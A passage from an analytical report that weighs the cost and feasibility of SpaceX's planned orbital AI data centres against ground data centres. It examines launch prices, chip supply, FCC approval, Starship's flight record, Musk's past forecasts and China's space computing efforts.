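| Staff, maintenance and taxes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra satellites and launches for failures | 0 | 15.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Total | 33.1 | 101.5 | 43.5 | 40.4 |

These totals exclude interest. At 8% a year, interest would add about $3 to the cost of the building and $4 to that of the satellite and its launch at $200 per kilogram, so it makes little difference at that launch price.

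At $200 per kilogram, launching the satellite costs about as much as orbit saves on electricity. Orbit is still more expensive because of the satellite itself, which wears out in five years, while a building lasts for twenty. Even free launches would not close the gap. To match the cost of computing on the ground, SpaceX would have to build the satellite for about $2 per watt if launches cost $200 per kilogram, or about $4 per watt if they cost $34 per kilogram. Solar cells are cheap enough that this isn't impossible, but both targets are well below any of the hardware figures above.

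### Which assumption matters most

At today's prices, launch matters most. It accounts for about $62 of the $101.50, counting the launches needed to make up for failures. Once the price is down to $200, other assumptions matter more:

| Change | Effect on the cost of orbit at $200/kg |
|---|---|
| Satellites and their chips last three years instead of five | about +$25 |
| Satellite hardware costs $22 per watt | +$15 |
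| Manufacturers replace failed chips free on the ground | +$7 |
| Satellite weighs 40 grams per watt | +$6.50 |
| Launch price falls to $34 | −$3 |
| Satellite hardware costs $4 per watt | −$8 |

Nobody has measured the most important number, which is how long an AI satellite keeps doing useful work. Forethought assumes that 9% of computing capacity fails each year, based on a Meta cluster of 16,384 chips that had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. This rate may be too high, because a fault that stops a training run doesn't always destroy the chip. Musk told Patel that chips are quite reliable once the early failures are over.

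Chips can also become obsolete before they fail. If chips on the ground improved by 20% a year, the 1.27 in Turyshev's formula would become 1.93. But chips on the ground become obsolete just as fast, so this is a disadvantage of orbit only to the extent that the owner has to throw away a working satellite along with its old chips. On the ground, the owner can put new chips in the same building.

The cost on the ground also varies. Forethought estimates that an off-grid data centre powered by its own solar panels and batteries costs about $5 more per watt over five years than one on the grid. That would raise the ground's total to about $38 per watt, close to the cost of orbit at $34 per kilogram. But SpaceX builds unusually cheaply on the ground, which makes it harder for its own satellites to compete. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft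 of the filing put the company's first two Colossus II clusters at $2.70 per watt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark.

### When a power shortage justifies the extra cost

Musk's reply to Patel works when waiting for power costs more than going to orbit. Chips go out of date even in a warehouse, so a year without electricity loses roughly a year's earnings. The longest delay worth avoiding is:

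delay = extra cost of orbit ÷ yearly earnings

At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, computing in orbit costs $10.40 more per watt than on the ground. By Musk's figures, a watt now earns $50 a year, so going to orbit would be worth the extra cost if it avoided a delay of more than two and a half months. At today's launch price, the extra cost is $68 per watt, and orbit would have to avoid a delay of 16 months. If a watt earned $10 a year, as Musk assumed in his calculation for Baron, those delays would rise to one year and nearly seven years.

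This argument is much better than Patel's percentage suggests, but it depends on two conditions. The satellites must be available sooner than power on the ground, and SpaceX does not expect large numbers of them before 2028. There must also be no cheaper way to power the computers on the ground. The $5 premium for solar panels and batteries is about half the premium for orbit at $200 per kilogram, so a company that could get the land, permits and panels would choose solar power on the ground first.

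Cheaper chips would do far more than cheaper launches to make computing possible at the scale Musk named, whether in orbit or on the ground. Adding 200 gigawatts a year would cost about $8.7 trillion a year in orbit, or nearly 30% of the American economy, if launches cost $200 per kilogram. On the ground it would cost $6.6 trillion, or about 22%. Chips and servers make up $5.1 trillion of each total. If the computing earned $10 per watt a year, it would bring in $50 per watt over five years, leaving a profit of $6.50 per watt in orbit and nearly $17 on the ground. Orbit would therefore be affordable if no more capacity could be built on the ground.

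### Published estimates and why they disagree

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 of what computing in orbit would cost range from roughly the same as on the ground, if launch costs $200 per kilogram, to more than twice as much. They differ largely because they include different expenses.

The most favourable comparison comes from the Suncatcher paper by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, who used the lighter version of the Starlink v2 mini and assumed that it lasts five years. At a launch price of $200 per kilogram, launching the satellite would cost $810 a year per kilowatt of power, while American data centres pay between $570 and $3,000 a year per kilowatt for power. At $3,600 per kilogram, the launch would cost $14,700 a year per kilowatt. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the satellite, and the paper states that it is not a full economic analysis.

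The team expects the price to reach $200 around 2035. SpaceX's prices have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched doubled. Getting from $1,800 to $200 at that rate takes nearly ten doublings, from 400 tonnes to about 370,000:

$1,800 × 0.8^9.85 ≈ $200

That is about 1,800 Starship launches, or 180 a year for ten years. The result depends heavily on the starting point, as the paper acknowledges, and it treats a new kind of rocket as a continuation of the old ones. With 70% fewer launches, the price would still fall to about $300.

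Turyshev compares the satellite and its launch with the buildings and power equipment they replace, which he puts at $10 to $40 per watt. His satellite weighs about 40 kilograms per kilowatt, so to match the ground, building and launching it can together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The Falcon 9 launch price alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit. His main test favors orbit in one way, because it compares purchase costs without counting the satellite's shorter life, which he deals with separately.

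Forethought's model is the most complete. It includes chips, repairs and operating costs, and finds orbit dearer at $250 per kilogram but slightly cheaper at $100. Its figures are for one gigawatt over five years:

| Forethought's scenario | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, solar with gas as a backup | $36.8 billion |
| Ground, off the grid with full battery storage | $42.5 billion |
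| Orbit at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

The orbital cases with lower launch prices also assume lighter computers and better cooling. Forethought's launch schedule implies a mass of about 41 kilograms per kilowatt. Subtracting chips, launch and failures from the $100 case leaves only about $3 per watt for building the satellite, or roughly $80 per kilogram. That is a few times the price of a family car by weight, but very cheap for a spacecraft. With a satellite that cheap, the comparison above would also show orbit costing about the same as the ground at a launch price of $100. The two calculations therefore differ mainly in their assumed manufacturing costs.

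The estimates also differ widely on mass. SpaceX's target for a whole satellite is 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt, less than the 16.9 Turyshev allows for the solar panels alone. He adds 12.5 for the radiator and between 5 and 30 for the structure, computers and everything else. Harper's design comes to 41.4 kilograms per kilowatt. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost about $8 per watt to launch and $8 to build, compared with $10 to $14 for a building on the ground. He thinks launch prices would have to fall to between $50 and $150 per kilogram for orbit to compete widely. If SpaceX meets its mass target, these estimates of launch costs are too high, but the estimates of what the satellite costs to build could still be right.

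Estimates based on present prices are much higher. *Orbital Compute*, a blog post, reports a model by the analyst McCalip in which a satellite costs $9 per watt and its launch $22.20 per watt. Energy in that model costs $891 per megawatt-hour, compared with $398 on the ground. The Futurum Group puts the present cost at $75 per watt and says most of it is the rocket. But its figures of $1,400 per kilogram and 40 watts per kilogram give a launch cost of only $35 per watt, so the total must include something else. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching a processor with its share of the satellite would cost $1,600 at $100 per kilogram and $16,300 at $1,000 per kilogram. The higher launch price is near the top of current industry estimates for Starship. Both figures assume 16 kilograms per processor. SpaceX's AI1 would weigh about 29 kilograms per processor, so its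 launch would cost nearly twice as much per processor.

All of this applies to inference, or answering users' requests. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* found that training a leading model across 8,000 satellites would cost more than 100 times as much as on the ground, because today's laser links would leave most of the chips idle. Its author, Kees van Berkel of Eindhoven University of Technology, calls this a rough indication, and faster links would reduce the extra cost. He is more optimistic about inference. Using Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, he estimates that launching a gigawatt of computing would cost $2 billion, which is small compared with the $35 billion to $60 billion cost of a data centre on the ground.

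Van Berkel also points to costs that SpaceX itself would not pay. Satellites burn up at the end of their lives and leave aluminium oxide in the upper atmosphere. A simulation by American government scientists found that burning up 10,000 tonnes of satellites a year would measurably warm the upper atmosphere. Musk's plan for 100 gigawatts a year would eventually bring down a hundred times as much.

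### What supporters and critics sell

The companies most confident about computing in orbit sell something that would go there. Musk told Baron, as Rogers reported, that the "cost of intelligence in space is dramatically less than the ground" once launches are cheap. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company believes satellites will handle heavy AI work at far greater scale and efficiency than data centres on the ground. But Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported that an earlier version warned the technology was unproven and might never be profitable. Lawyers put such warnings in every prospectus to protect the company from lawsuits, so this one is weak evidence that SpaceX doubts its plan, but it does show that the company would not promise investors what Musk was saying in public.

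Google rents out its own AI chips and is testing them in orbit, but its researchers claim only that launch costs could stop being prohibitive by the mid-2030s. Nvidia sells chips for use in orbit and on the ground, so it benefits either way. The Next Web reports that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, has applied to launch 51,600 data centre satellites. Starcloud, the startup that put an Nvidia H100 in orbit, has published cost estimates that Forethought considers too optimistic.

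The sceptics mostly have less at stake. Turyshev works for a NASA laboratory and thinks satellites that process data collected in space make more sense than satellites competing with data centres on the ground. Van Berkel is an academic who also consults for Snapchat's owner, Snap. Brendan Burke, a research director at the market analysis firm Futurum Group, takes a middle position. He compares the $75 per watt for orbit with the $100 per watt given by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and finds them surprisingly close. But Huang's figure presumably includes the chips, and if the $75 does not, the difference is larger than it appears. Burke calls cheap launch necessary but not sufficient, which agrees with the calculation above.

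### The 36-month forecast

On Cheeky Pint, Musk predicted that space would be "by far the cheapest place to put AI" within 36 months (by February 2029), and perhaps within 30 (by August 2028). The forecast is very unlikely to come true.

Even if SpaceX keeps to its schedule, nobody will know by February 2029 whether a Starmind satellite can last five years, which is the assumption that affects its cost most. Musk told Baron he was guessing that the first satellites would go up in the third quarter of 2027. In August he had said the fourth quarter, according to Open Magazine, and the June filing gave "as early as 2028". On the earliest of these dates, the oldest satellite would have been working for about 19 months by February 2029.

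Independent forecasts are later than Musk's. In May 2026, Forethought expected computing in orbit to become competitive with computing on the ground between 2029 and 2031 if Starship's development stayed on track. The consulting firm Bain & Company thinks orbital data centres could begin to grow in the early 2030s. Jonathan McDowell, an astronomer who keeps a widely used record of satellites, told Scientific American that he expects SpaceX to make Starship work, but not as quickly as some of its fans think.

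"By far" is even harder to justify. Even in Forethought's most favourable case, with launches at $50 per kilogram and much lighter computers, orbit is only 18% cheaper than the cheapest option on the ground. A more modest version of the forecast is more likely to be right. Around 2030, it could plausibly be cheaper for SpaceX to answer users' requests from a satellite launched at cost than from a new data centre that has to run on its own solar panels and batteries.

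## Whether SpaceX can reach the scale Musk named

SpaceX will probably have AI satellites in orbit by 2028, but it is very unlikely to add 100 gigawatts a year before the mid-2030s. Starship would have to fly about 39 times a day to carry that much, and so far it has reached orbit twice. Chip supply is just as tight a limit, because Musk expects the whole world to make enough chips for less than 50 gigawatts in 2027. Adding one gigawatt a year by about 2030 is a more realistic hope.

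### The schedule and SpaceX's warnings

Rogers reported that Musk told Baron that Starmind launches would start slowly around the third quarter of 2027 and reach "significant volume" in 2028 and "very, very large volume" in 2029. Musk gave no figure for either volume, so almost any outcome could count as a success.

Musk's date for the first launch moved earlier during 2026, which is unusual for him. At Davos in January he said AI in space was achievable within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. SpaceX's June filing gave 2028 at the earliest, and by August Musk was saying late 2027. Part of the later shift may only reflect lawyers' preference for cautious dates in filings. But the hardware has also progressed. Starship began delivering satellites in the second half of 2026, and Nvidia has unveiled its computer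 for Starmind, which could also be used in other AI spacecraft, according to Wall (2026), *The heart of Starmind*.

SpaceX also warned investors that orbital AI at scale would need "significantly more" chips "than are currently available to us", Tom's Hardware reported. Musk's own figures for chip production confirm the shortage.

In the filing, SpaceX also treats a terawatt a year as a separate, later goal. It told investors that a presence on the Moon would "enable terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth", which suggests that the company doesn't expect to reach that scale with satellites built and launched from Earth alone. The earlier draft's warning about unproven technology covered lunar industry as well as orbital computing, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). The top of Musk's range may therefore depend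 on an industry that does not exist yet.

### How many satellites and how many flights

With AI1 satellites at their peak draw of 150 kilowatts, adding 100 gigawatts a year would take:

100,000,000 kW ÷ 150 kW ≈ 667,000 satellites a year

At AI1's average draw of 120 kilowatts, the number would be about 833,000.

SpaceX has not published the satellite's mass, but its power target implies a mass of about 2.1 tonnes. The company designed the current version of Starship, V3, to carry 100 tonnes to orbit and return intact, so one flight could lift about 46 satellites if they fit inside. The table uses these figures.

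| Added each year | Satellites | Mass in tonnes | Starship flights | Flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 6,700 | 14,300 | 143 | 0.4 |
| 10 GW | 67,000 | 143,000 | 1,430 | 4 |
| 100 GW | 667,000 | 1.4 million | 14,300 | 39 |
| 200 GW | 1.3 million | 2.9 million | 28,600 | 78 |
| 1 TW | 6.7 million | 14 million | 143,000 | 391 |

By the end of March 2026, SpaceX had put a total of about 7,400 tonnes into orbit, using about 650 launches. One gigawatt of Starmind weighs nearly twice that total, and 100 gigawatts weighs 193 times that total.

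Musk told Baron that about 11,000 Starlink satellites are in orbit, according to 网易. SpaceX took seven years to reach that number. At 100 gigawatts a year, it would have to launch that many satellites every six days. Power is a fairer comparison because an AI1 is much bigger than a Starlink. If every Starlink had 28 kilowatts of solar panels, the figure Google's researchers give for a recent version, the whole fleet would generate about 0.3 gigawatts.

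With larger satellites, SpaceX would need fewer of them. If each drew 250 kilowatts, the solar capacity that Jin reported in October, 100 gigawatts would take 400,000 satellites and a terawatt would take 4 million. But the total mass, and therefore the number of flights, would stay the same unless SpaceX also got more power out of each tonne, and it could easily get less. At the 41 kilograms per kilowatt that Harper and Forethought assume, 100 gigawatts a year would take 41,000 flights, or 112 a day.

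Making the satellites may be easier than launching them. Tesla built about 1.6 million cars in 2025, and many of them weigh about as much as an AI1 would. Building 667,000 satellites a year would mean producing fewer units and less total weight than Tesla did. The solar panels would be harder for an American manufacturer to make. A hundred gigawatts of panels is nearly four times what the United States installed on the ground in 2025, though only about a third of what China installed.

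Unlike a car, a satellite also has to work for years without repair. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Scientific American that the AI satellites look larger and more complicated than Starlinks, and that their elaborate cooling gives them more ways to fail. He expects even tiny failure rates to cause large problems at this scale. After five years at 100 gigawatts a year, about 3.3 million satellites would be in orbit. If 1% died each year, SpaceX would lose 33,000 annually, three times as many as it operates now.

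### Permission for one million satellites

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' radio links, has given SpaceX permission to launch up to one million Starmind satellites. SpaceX applied on 30 January 2026 (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026), and the commission approved the request on 25 November. The satellites may fly at heights between 500 and 1,002 kilometres (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026).

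At 150 kilowatts each, a million satellites would total 150 gigawatts, less than the 200 gigawatts Musk speaks of adding in a single year. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX could keep a million in orbit by launching 200,000 a year, which amounts to 30 gigawatts a year. The approval therefore covers a very large business, but launching 100 gigawatts a year would use it up in 18 months. SpaceX would then need permission for several million more satellites, or much more powerful ones.

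The FCC's deadlines are loose enough that SpaceX could meet all of them and still be far behind Musk's schedule. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists them as one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. That amounts to 15 gigawatts by 2035, 75 by 2038 and 150 by 2040. These dates are limits, not forecasts of when SpaceX will launch. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) reported that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX has to launch all the satellites. The two accounts can both be right if the only penalty for missing a deadline is losing the right to launch the remainder.

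Astronomers and the Secure World Foundation, which works on the safe use of space, had raised concerns about the night sky, the atmosphere and collisions. According to Smith, the FCC replied that it had no jurisdiction over effects on the environment or astronomy. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, presented the approval as a way to extend America's lead in AI. Given that position, the FCC is unlikely to hold Starmind back.

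Launch permits are a tighter limit for now. Federal environmental reviews that finished in 2025 and early 2026 covered up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas and 120 from two sites in Florida. The total of 145 is almost exactly the number needed to launch one gigawatt a year. The government could raise these limits, but people who live near the launch sites may object to the noise, just as people object to data centres near their homes.

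### Starship's record

SpaceX has flown a full-size Starship 15 times since 2023. The early flights were suborbital tests, and several ended in explosions. The rocket first reached orbit in September 2026, on a flight of about three hours.

Starship's fifteenth flight took off from Texas on 13 November, a week after Musk's interview with Baron. The upper stage, which SpaceX calls the ship, released 26 of the new V3 Starlink satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. About 22.5 hours after launch, two mechanical arms caught it in the air beside the launch tower, the first time a ship had returned from orbit this way. Cosmic Log's *SpaceX catches a Starship from orbit for the first time* (2026) reported that all 26 satellites were in good health.

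ABC News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (2026) reports that the booster's engines stopped too early on the way down, its guidance system steered it away from the tower, and it destroyed itself over the Gulf of Mexico. SpaceX had caught boosters on three earlier flights, so it has now recovered both stages of the rocket, but never on the same flight.

The catch matters to Musk's argument because Starmind would be prohibitively expensive if SpaceX threw away a ship on every flight. But it does not yet show that the ship is cheap to reuse. By mid-November no ship had flown twice, and engineers still had to inspect the heat shield of the one they caught. NASA's Space Shuttle also returned from orbit intact, but it needed months of work before it could fly again.

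It is also unclear how much Starship can carry. SpaceX has said one Starship could carry up to 60 V3 Starlinks, and this flight carried 26. A dawn-dusk orbit also takes more fuel to reach than the orbits most Starlinks use, because a rocket heading nearly north or south gets no push from the Earth's rotation. Starship will therefore carry less than its nominal 100 tonnes to the orbits that suit Starmind best, at least until SpaceX builds its planned larger version, which should carry about 200 tonnes.

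Musk told Baron that SpaceX could in principle relaunch the same booster every hour. The ship needs longer because, as the Earth turns, the launch site passes under its orbit only about every 12 hours. Launches to a dawn-dusk orbit are also limited to the times when the site passes under it, around sunrise and sunset. If each pad had a two-hour window at both times and launched once an hour, it could make four flights a day, and 100 gigawatts a year would take ten pads working at that pace every day. SpaceX now launches Starship from Texas, expects to start in Florida within months and has another site planned in Louisiana.

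SpaceX would also have to build nearly 290 ships a year if each lasted for 50 flights. Launching 100 gigawatts a year would take methane equal to roughly 2% of American natural gas production. Launching a terawatt a year would take about a fifth, which is a lot of fuel for a plan meant to escape an energy shortage, although the satellites would generate as much energy within months.

SpaceX also needs these flights for projects other than Starmind. NASA is paying for Starship to land astronauts on the Moon, possibly as early as 2028. Musk also told Baron that SpaceX would launch ten times as many V3 Starlinks as it has of the previous version. If he meant about 100,000 satellites, launching them would take almost 1,700 flights, even at 60 per flight.

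Falcon 9, the busiest rocket in the world, flew about 165 times in 2025. If Starship flew that often in 2029, carrying a full 100 tonnes of Starmind satellites each time, it would launch a little over one gigawatt of computing. That would be an extraordinary achievement for a rocket that first reached orbit in 2026. SpaceX's two Colossus sites already provided about that much computing on the ground by June 2026.

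### The chips to put in them

SpaceX needs chips as well as rockets, and it has far too few for either end of Musk's range. Even 100 gigawatts a year would require more than twice the 35 to 45 gigawatts of chips he expects the world to make in 2027.

Musk's answer is Terafab, the chip factory that SpaceX is planning with Tesla and the American chipmaker Intel. Its target of one terawatt a year is 22 to 29 times his forecast for world production in 2027, which the summary on 网易 rounds up to 30 times. The summary gives no date for reaching the target. One of its headings suggests next year, but Musk mentioned next year only to compare the target with world production.

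What SpaceX and its partners have built so far is small beside the target:

- In April 2026 construction began on one site, at Tesla's factory in Austin, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas* (2026). Musk described a research factory there to Baron.
- In June SpaceX told investors that it had agreed only a general framework with Tesla. The partners had not settled any timeline or spending for specific projects, and Tesla and Intel have no obligation to stay.
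- Later that month the project hired Gary Jiang, who had spent 18 years at Intel, to run it. Zafar (2026), in *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager*, put its cost at $55 billion.
- By August there was a plan for the main production site, with 100 million square feet of space and an initial investment of $16.8 billion, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* reported. The site is in Grimes County, Texas.
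- In October Frank (2026), in *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory*, still called Terafab a "proposed facility".

The processors for a terawatt of computing a year would take roughly 16 million wafers, the silicon discs on which chipmakers print circuits. One wafer yields about 30 processors of the size Nvidia now makes, and each processor accounts for about 2.1 kilowatts in an AI1 satellite, so a wafer provides about 60 kilowatts of computing. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, can process about 16 million wafers a year across all its factories, most of which make simpler chips. Memory chips would take many more wafers.

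An advanced factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month costs around $30 billion. At that price, if everything worked, the initial investment would buy enough capacity to make about 20 gigawatts of chips a year, and the full $55 billion would buy enough for nearly 70. The factories for a terawatt a year would cost about $800 billion, which is less than the AI industry now spends on capital equipment in a year.

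Making the chips will probably be harder than paying for the plant. New chipmakers struggle because the process takes hundreds of steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin the wafer. Intel has made chips for more than half a century and still fell behind TSMC. An experienced company usually needs three years or more to go from an empty site to large-scale production, so the Grimes County plant is unlikely to supply many chips for the "very, very large volume" of 2029. The first Starmind satellites will use Nvidia chips.

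Musk thinks he can learn faster than other chipmakers. He told Baron that a wafer spends more than half its time in a factory being moved or waiting, and that useful work takes up only about 20%. By designing, making and testing chips under one roof, he hopes to cut a cycle of experiments from a year to a month. This is a good reason to expect faster learning, but less reason to expect higher output, because wafers mostly wait for machines that are busy with other wafers. Shorter queues would get each experiment finished sooner, but the factory would still need more machines to make more chips.

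### Renting computers to rivals

SpaceX already has a large computing business on the ground, and it is growing much faster than any orbital computing business could before 2029. Revenue from SpaceX's AI division was $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, $2.56 billion in the second and $7.56 billion in the third. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that the third-quarter figure exceeded revenue from Starlink and the company's other communications services. SpaceX's tenants Anthropic and Google compete with its Grok models, and Musk told Baron that the company rents out new data centres only until Grok needs them.

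These results partly test the $50 per watt a year that Musk's figures imply. At the third-quarter rate, the whole division would bring in about $30 billion a year. It had roughly one gigawatt of computing in June and has probably added more since. Its revenue also includes Grok subscriptions, the social network X and the newly acquired coding company Cursor. Rented computing therefore earned less than $30 per watt a year, although new contracts that started partway through the quarter would make the current rate higher. Even $20 would be double the $10 that Musk assumed for satellites.

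The profits help to pay for Starmind, but they also give SpaceX a reason to wait. A chip installed in a finished data centre can start earning money within weeks, while the same chip in a satellite has to wait for a launch. As long as chips are scarce and SpaceX can find power for them on the ground, it gives up a paying customer for each one it sends to orbit. The plan makes commercial sense only once SpaceX has more chips than it can power on the ground.

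Capital is the other limit. Under the cost comparison's assumptions, a watt in orbit costs about $38.50 up front for the chips, the satellite and a launch at $200 per kilogram. Analysts expect SpaceX to invest about $70 billion in 2026 and $197 billion in 2028, according to Gerut. If SpaceX spent all the 2028 money on Starmind, it could launch about 5 gigawatts. Launching 100 gigawatts a year would cost nearly $3.9 trillion annually.

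Musk expects revenue to grow enough to change this. He told Baron that SpaceX would pass $100 billion in annualised revenue in December 2026 and would probably pass $500 billion a year later, though he said the second figure was not a promise. The first looks achievable, since third-quarter revenue was $14.6 billion and the 70% growth he expects in the fourth quarter would take the annual rate to about $99 billion. But even if SpaceX had no other costs, $500 billion would pay for only 13 gigawatts a year. To reach 100 gigawatts a year, it would need either customers who buy the satellites themselves or chips that cost far less than Nvidia's.

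### Musk's record on dates

Musk's forecasts tend to come true late, and the delay is shortest when the hardware is nearly ready. The table lists some forecasts that matter for Starmind, including two from SpaceX itself.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 2011: Falcon Heavy will fly in 2013 | It flew in 2018 |
| 2015: Starlink will start service in about five years | It started in 2020 |
| About 2015: Starlink will earn more than $30 billion in 2025 (SpaceX) | The division earned $11.4 billion |
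| 2017: cargo ships will land on Mars in 2022 | None has left yet |
| April 2019: Tesla will have a million robotaxis in 2020 | It had none that year |
| September 2019: Starship could reach orbit within six months | It took seven years |
| June 2026: Starship will deliver payloads in the second half of the year (SpaceX) | It did |
| November 2026: SpaceX will try to catch a ship in about a week | It caught one eight days later |

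A different selection could make Musk look better or worse. He has also built things faster than his competitors thought possible, such as the first Colossus cluster, which SpaceX brought online in 122 days.

Starlink is the closest precedent for Starmind. Musk was right that SpaceX could build a satellite internet service, which many people doubted, and about when it would begin. SpaceX was wrong about how fast the service would grow, by a factor of nearly three in revenue. If Starmind grew only as fast as Starlink did, it would have 11,000 satellites with about 1.7 gigawatts in 2034, seven years after its first launch.

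Starship should allow faster growth than that, since it can carry several times as much as Falcon 9. If SpaceX reached one gigawatt a year in 2029 and then doubled its launches every year, it would reach 100 gigawatts a year in about 2036, 200 in 2037 and a terawatt in 2039. SpaceX has never kept up such a pace for long. Its launches rose from 13 in 2019 to about 165 in 2025, or 53% a year. At that rate, it would reach 100 gigawatts a year in about 2040.

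Both paths start from a good year in 2029, and on both, orbital computing would grow by less than 10 gigawatts a year until at least 2032. The United States would therefore have to power nearly all its new AI chips on the ground during the years when Musk expects China to catch up in chipmaking.

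## Whether China could do the same in orbit

Musk's condition, that China cannot reach the same computing power in space, is likely to hold for some years but probably not permanently. China has no rocket like Starship and too few advanced chips, so it is unlikely to match SpaceX in orbit before the mid-2030s. Meanwhile, it can power tens of gigawatts of new computing a year on the ground if it can obtain the chips.

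### How long a lead would last

If China can also compute in orbit, moving there gives the United States a lead only for as long as China takes to follow. Suppose SpaceX follows the faster growth path, doubling every year from one gigawatt in 2029 and leveling off at 200 gigawatts a year in 2037. Suppose China follows the same path after a delay, and satellites last five years.

| China's delay | American computing in orbit compared with China's, end of 2041 | China draws level |
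|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2.3 times | 2045 |
| 8 years | 32 times | 2049 |
| 11 years | about 330 times | 2052 |

As long as both countries keep doubling their computing in orbit, the ratio between them hardly changes. If China were four years behind, the United States would have about 16 times as much. That ratio would start to fall when SpaceX's capacity levels off, which could happen because it runs out of money, customers or room in orbit.

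The condition also covers only computing in space. China's electricity use grew by 56 gigawatts in 2025, so it could match the first several years of Starmind launches with data centres at home. It would need data centres in orbit only if American launches added more capacity than the Chinese grid could.

### China's computing satellites

China has launched at least 28 computing satellites. The main projects appear in *China targets new space-based computing network to process data born in orbit* (Ling, 2026), *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, 2026), and *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (China Daily, 2026).

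| Project | Leader | In orbit | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Body | Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed institute | 12, launched in May 2025 | About 100 by 2027, 1,000 by 2032 |
| Star Compute | ADA Space, a Chinese space AI company | Probably the same 12, plus 8 launched in October 2026 | About 1,000 before 2030, 2,800 before 2035 |
| Tiansuan | Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications | 8 by July 2026 | 300 |
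| Xingshu | Fudan University and a Shanghai company | None reported | About 1,000, no date |

Most of these satellites have a different purpose from Starmind's. Three-Body mainly processes data that satellites collect. Li Chao, an engineer at Zhejiang Lab, told China Daily that users can effectively use less than 10% of what satellites record because the links to the ground are too slow. Xingshu's developers have similar aims but also plan to rent out computing by the hour.

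This work would need little computing even at its largest. Li expects more than 3,000 imaging satellites by 2032 and estimates that processing all their data would take about 100,000 servers. Even if each server drew 10 kilowatts, the total would be one gigawatt. He also expects each extra satellite to add less value once a network covers the Earth well enough.

The existing satellites have very little computing power compared with AI data centres. Three-Body's first 12 can together perform 5 quadrillion calculations a second, roughly as many as two or three Nvidia H100 chips. The computer that Nvidia has designed for Starmind has a projected peak speed about 720 times as high, although the two figures may be for calculations at different levels of precision.

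Star Compute is the closest of the four to Starmind. ADA Space wants 2,400 of its satellites to run AI models and 400 to train them, and in November 2025 it announced that it had run Qwen3, a Chinese language model, in orbit. According to Deng, the satellites launched in October 2026 will try training models and test a liquid cooling system of about 10 kilowatts with large unfolding radiators. SpaceX's AI1 design has to get rid of 12 times as much heat on average. If each of the 2,800 satellites drew 10 kilowatts, the constellation would draw 28 megawatts. Starship could launch AI1 satellites with the same total power in about four flights.

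Tiansuan already has outside users. Global Times' *World’s first space-based computing cloud enters routine on-orbit service* (2026) reported that the service had completed hundreds of computing jobs for more than 100 users and could run large models on Chinese-made hardware. That averages only a few jobs per user, so the service is still experimental.

The state has bigger plans. In January 2026 the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), the country's main space contractor, announced that it would build "gigawatt-class" computing infrastructure in space over the next five years. A Beijing institute backed by the city government had already proposed a data centre of more than a gigawatt in a dawn-dusk orbit by 2035. These plans have a similar purpose to Musk's, but even a one-gigawatt system would weigh far more than China's current rockets could lift in five years.

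### China's reusable rockets

On 10 July 2026, China became the second country to recover a booster from an orbital launch. The Long March 10B, built by a CASC subsidiary, launched from Hainan on its first flight. Its booster returned about 11 minutes later and used four hooks to catch a net above a platform at sea. Billings (2026), in *China’s long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*, noted that nobody else had recovered a booster so cleanly on a rocket's first launch. The hooks weigh less than landing legs, which leaves more capacity for cargo.

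A second Chinese rocket, LandSpace's Zhuque-3, followed on 19 August, when its booster landed on its legs in the Gobi Desert. Like Starship, Zhuque-3 has a stainless steel body and burns methane, but it is much smaller and only its booster is reusable. Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026) called the mission a complete success, but Space Daily's *China’s LandSpace stuck the landing on 19 August* (2026) reported that the booster then fell over, apparently because a fire after touchdown had weakened one leg.

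Neither rocket had flown again by early December, although CASC had said it would reuse the July booster before the end of the year. Other Chinese companies are also close to having reusable rockets. A news summary, *China recovered its first reusable rocket and showed a new way* (2026), lists five more rockets that could soon become reusable, including Tianlong-3, which failed on its first flight in April. It also mentions Long March 9, a planned rocket the size of Starship. Chinese officials have given dates in the early 2030s for its first flight.

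China is closer to SpaceX in number of launches than in the mass it puts into orbit. SpaceX made almost twice as many orbital launches as China in 2025, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9 rockets into orbit in 2025* (2026). By 5 December 2026, SpaceX had made 132 orbital launches that year and China 89. But China used about 20 kinds of rocket, many of them small, while SpaceX relied almost entirely on Falcon 9.

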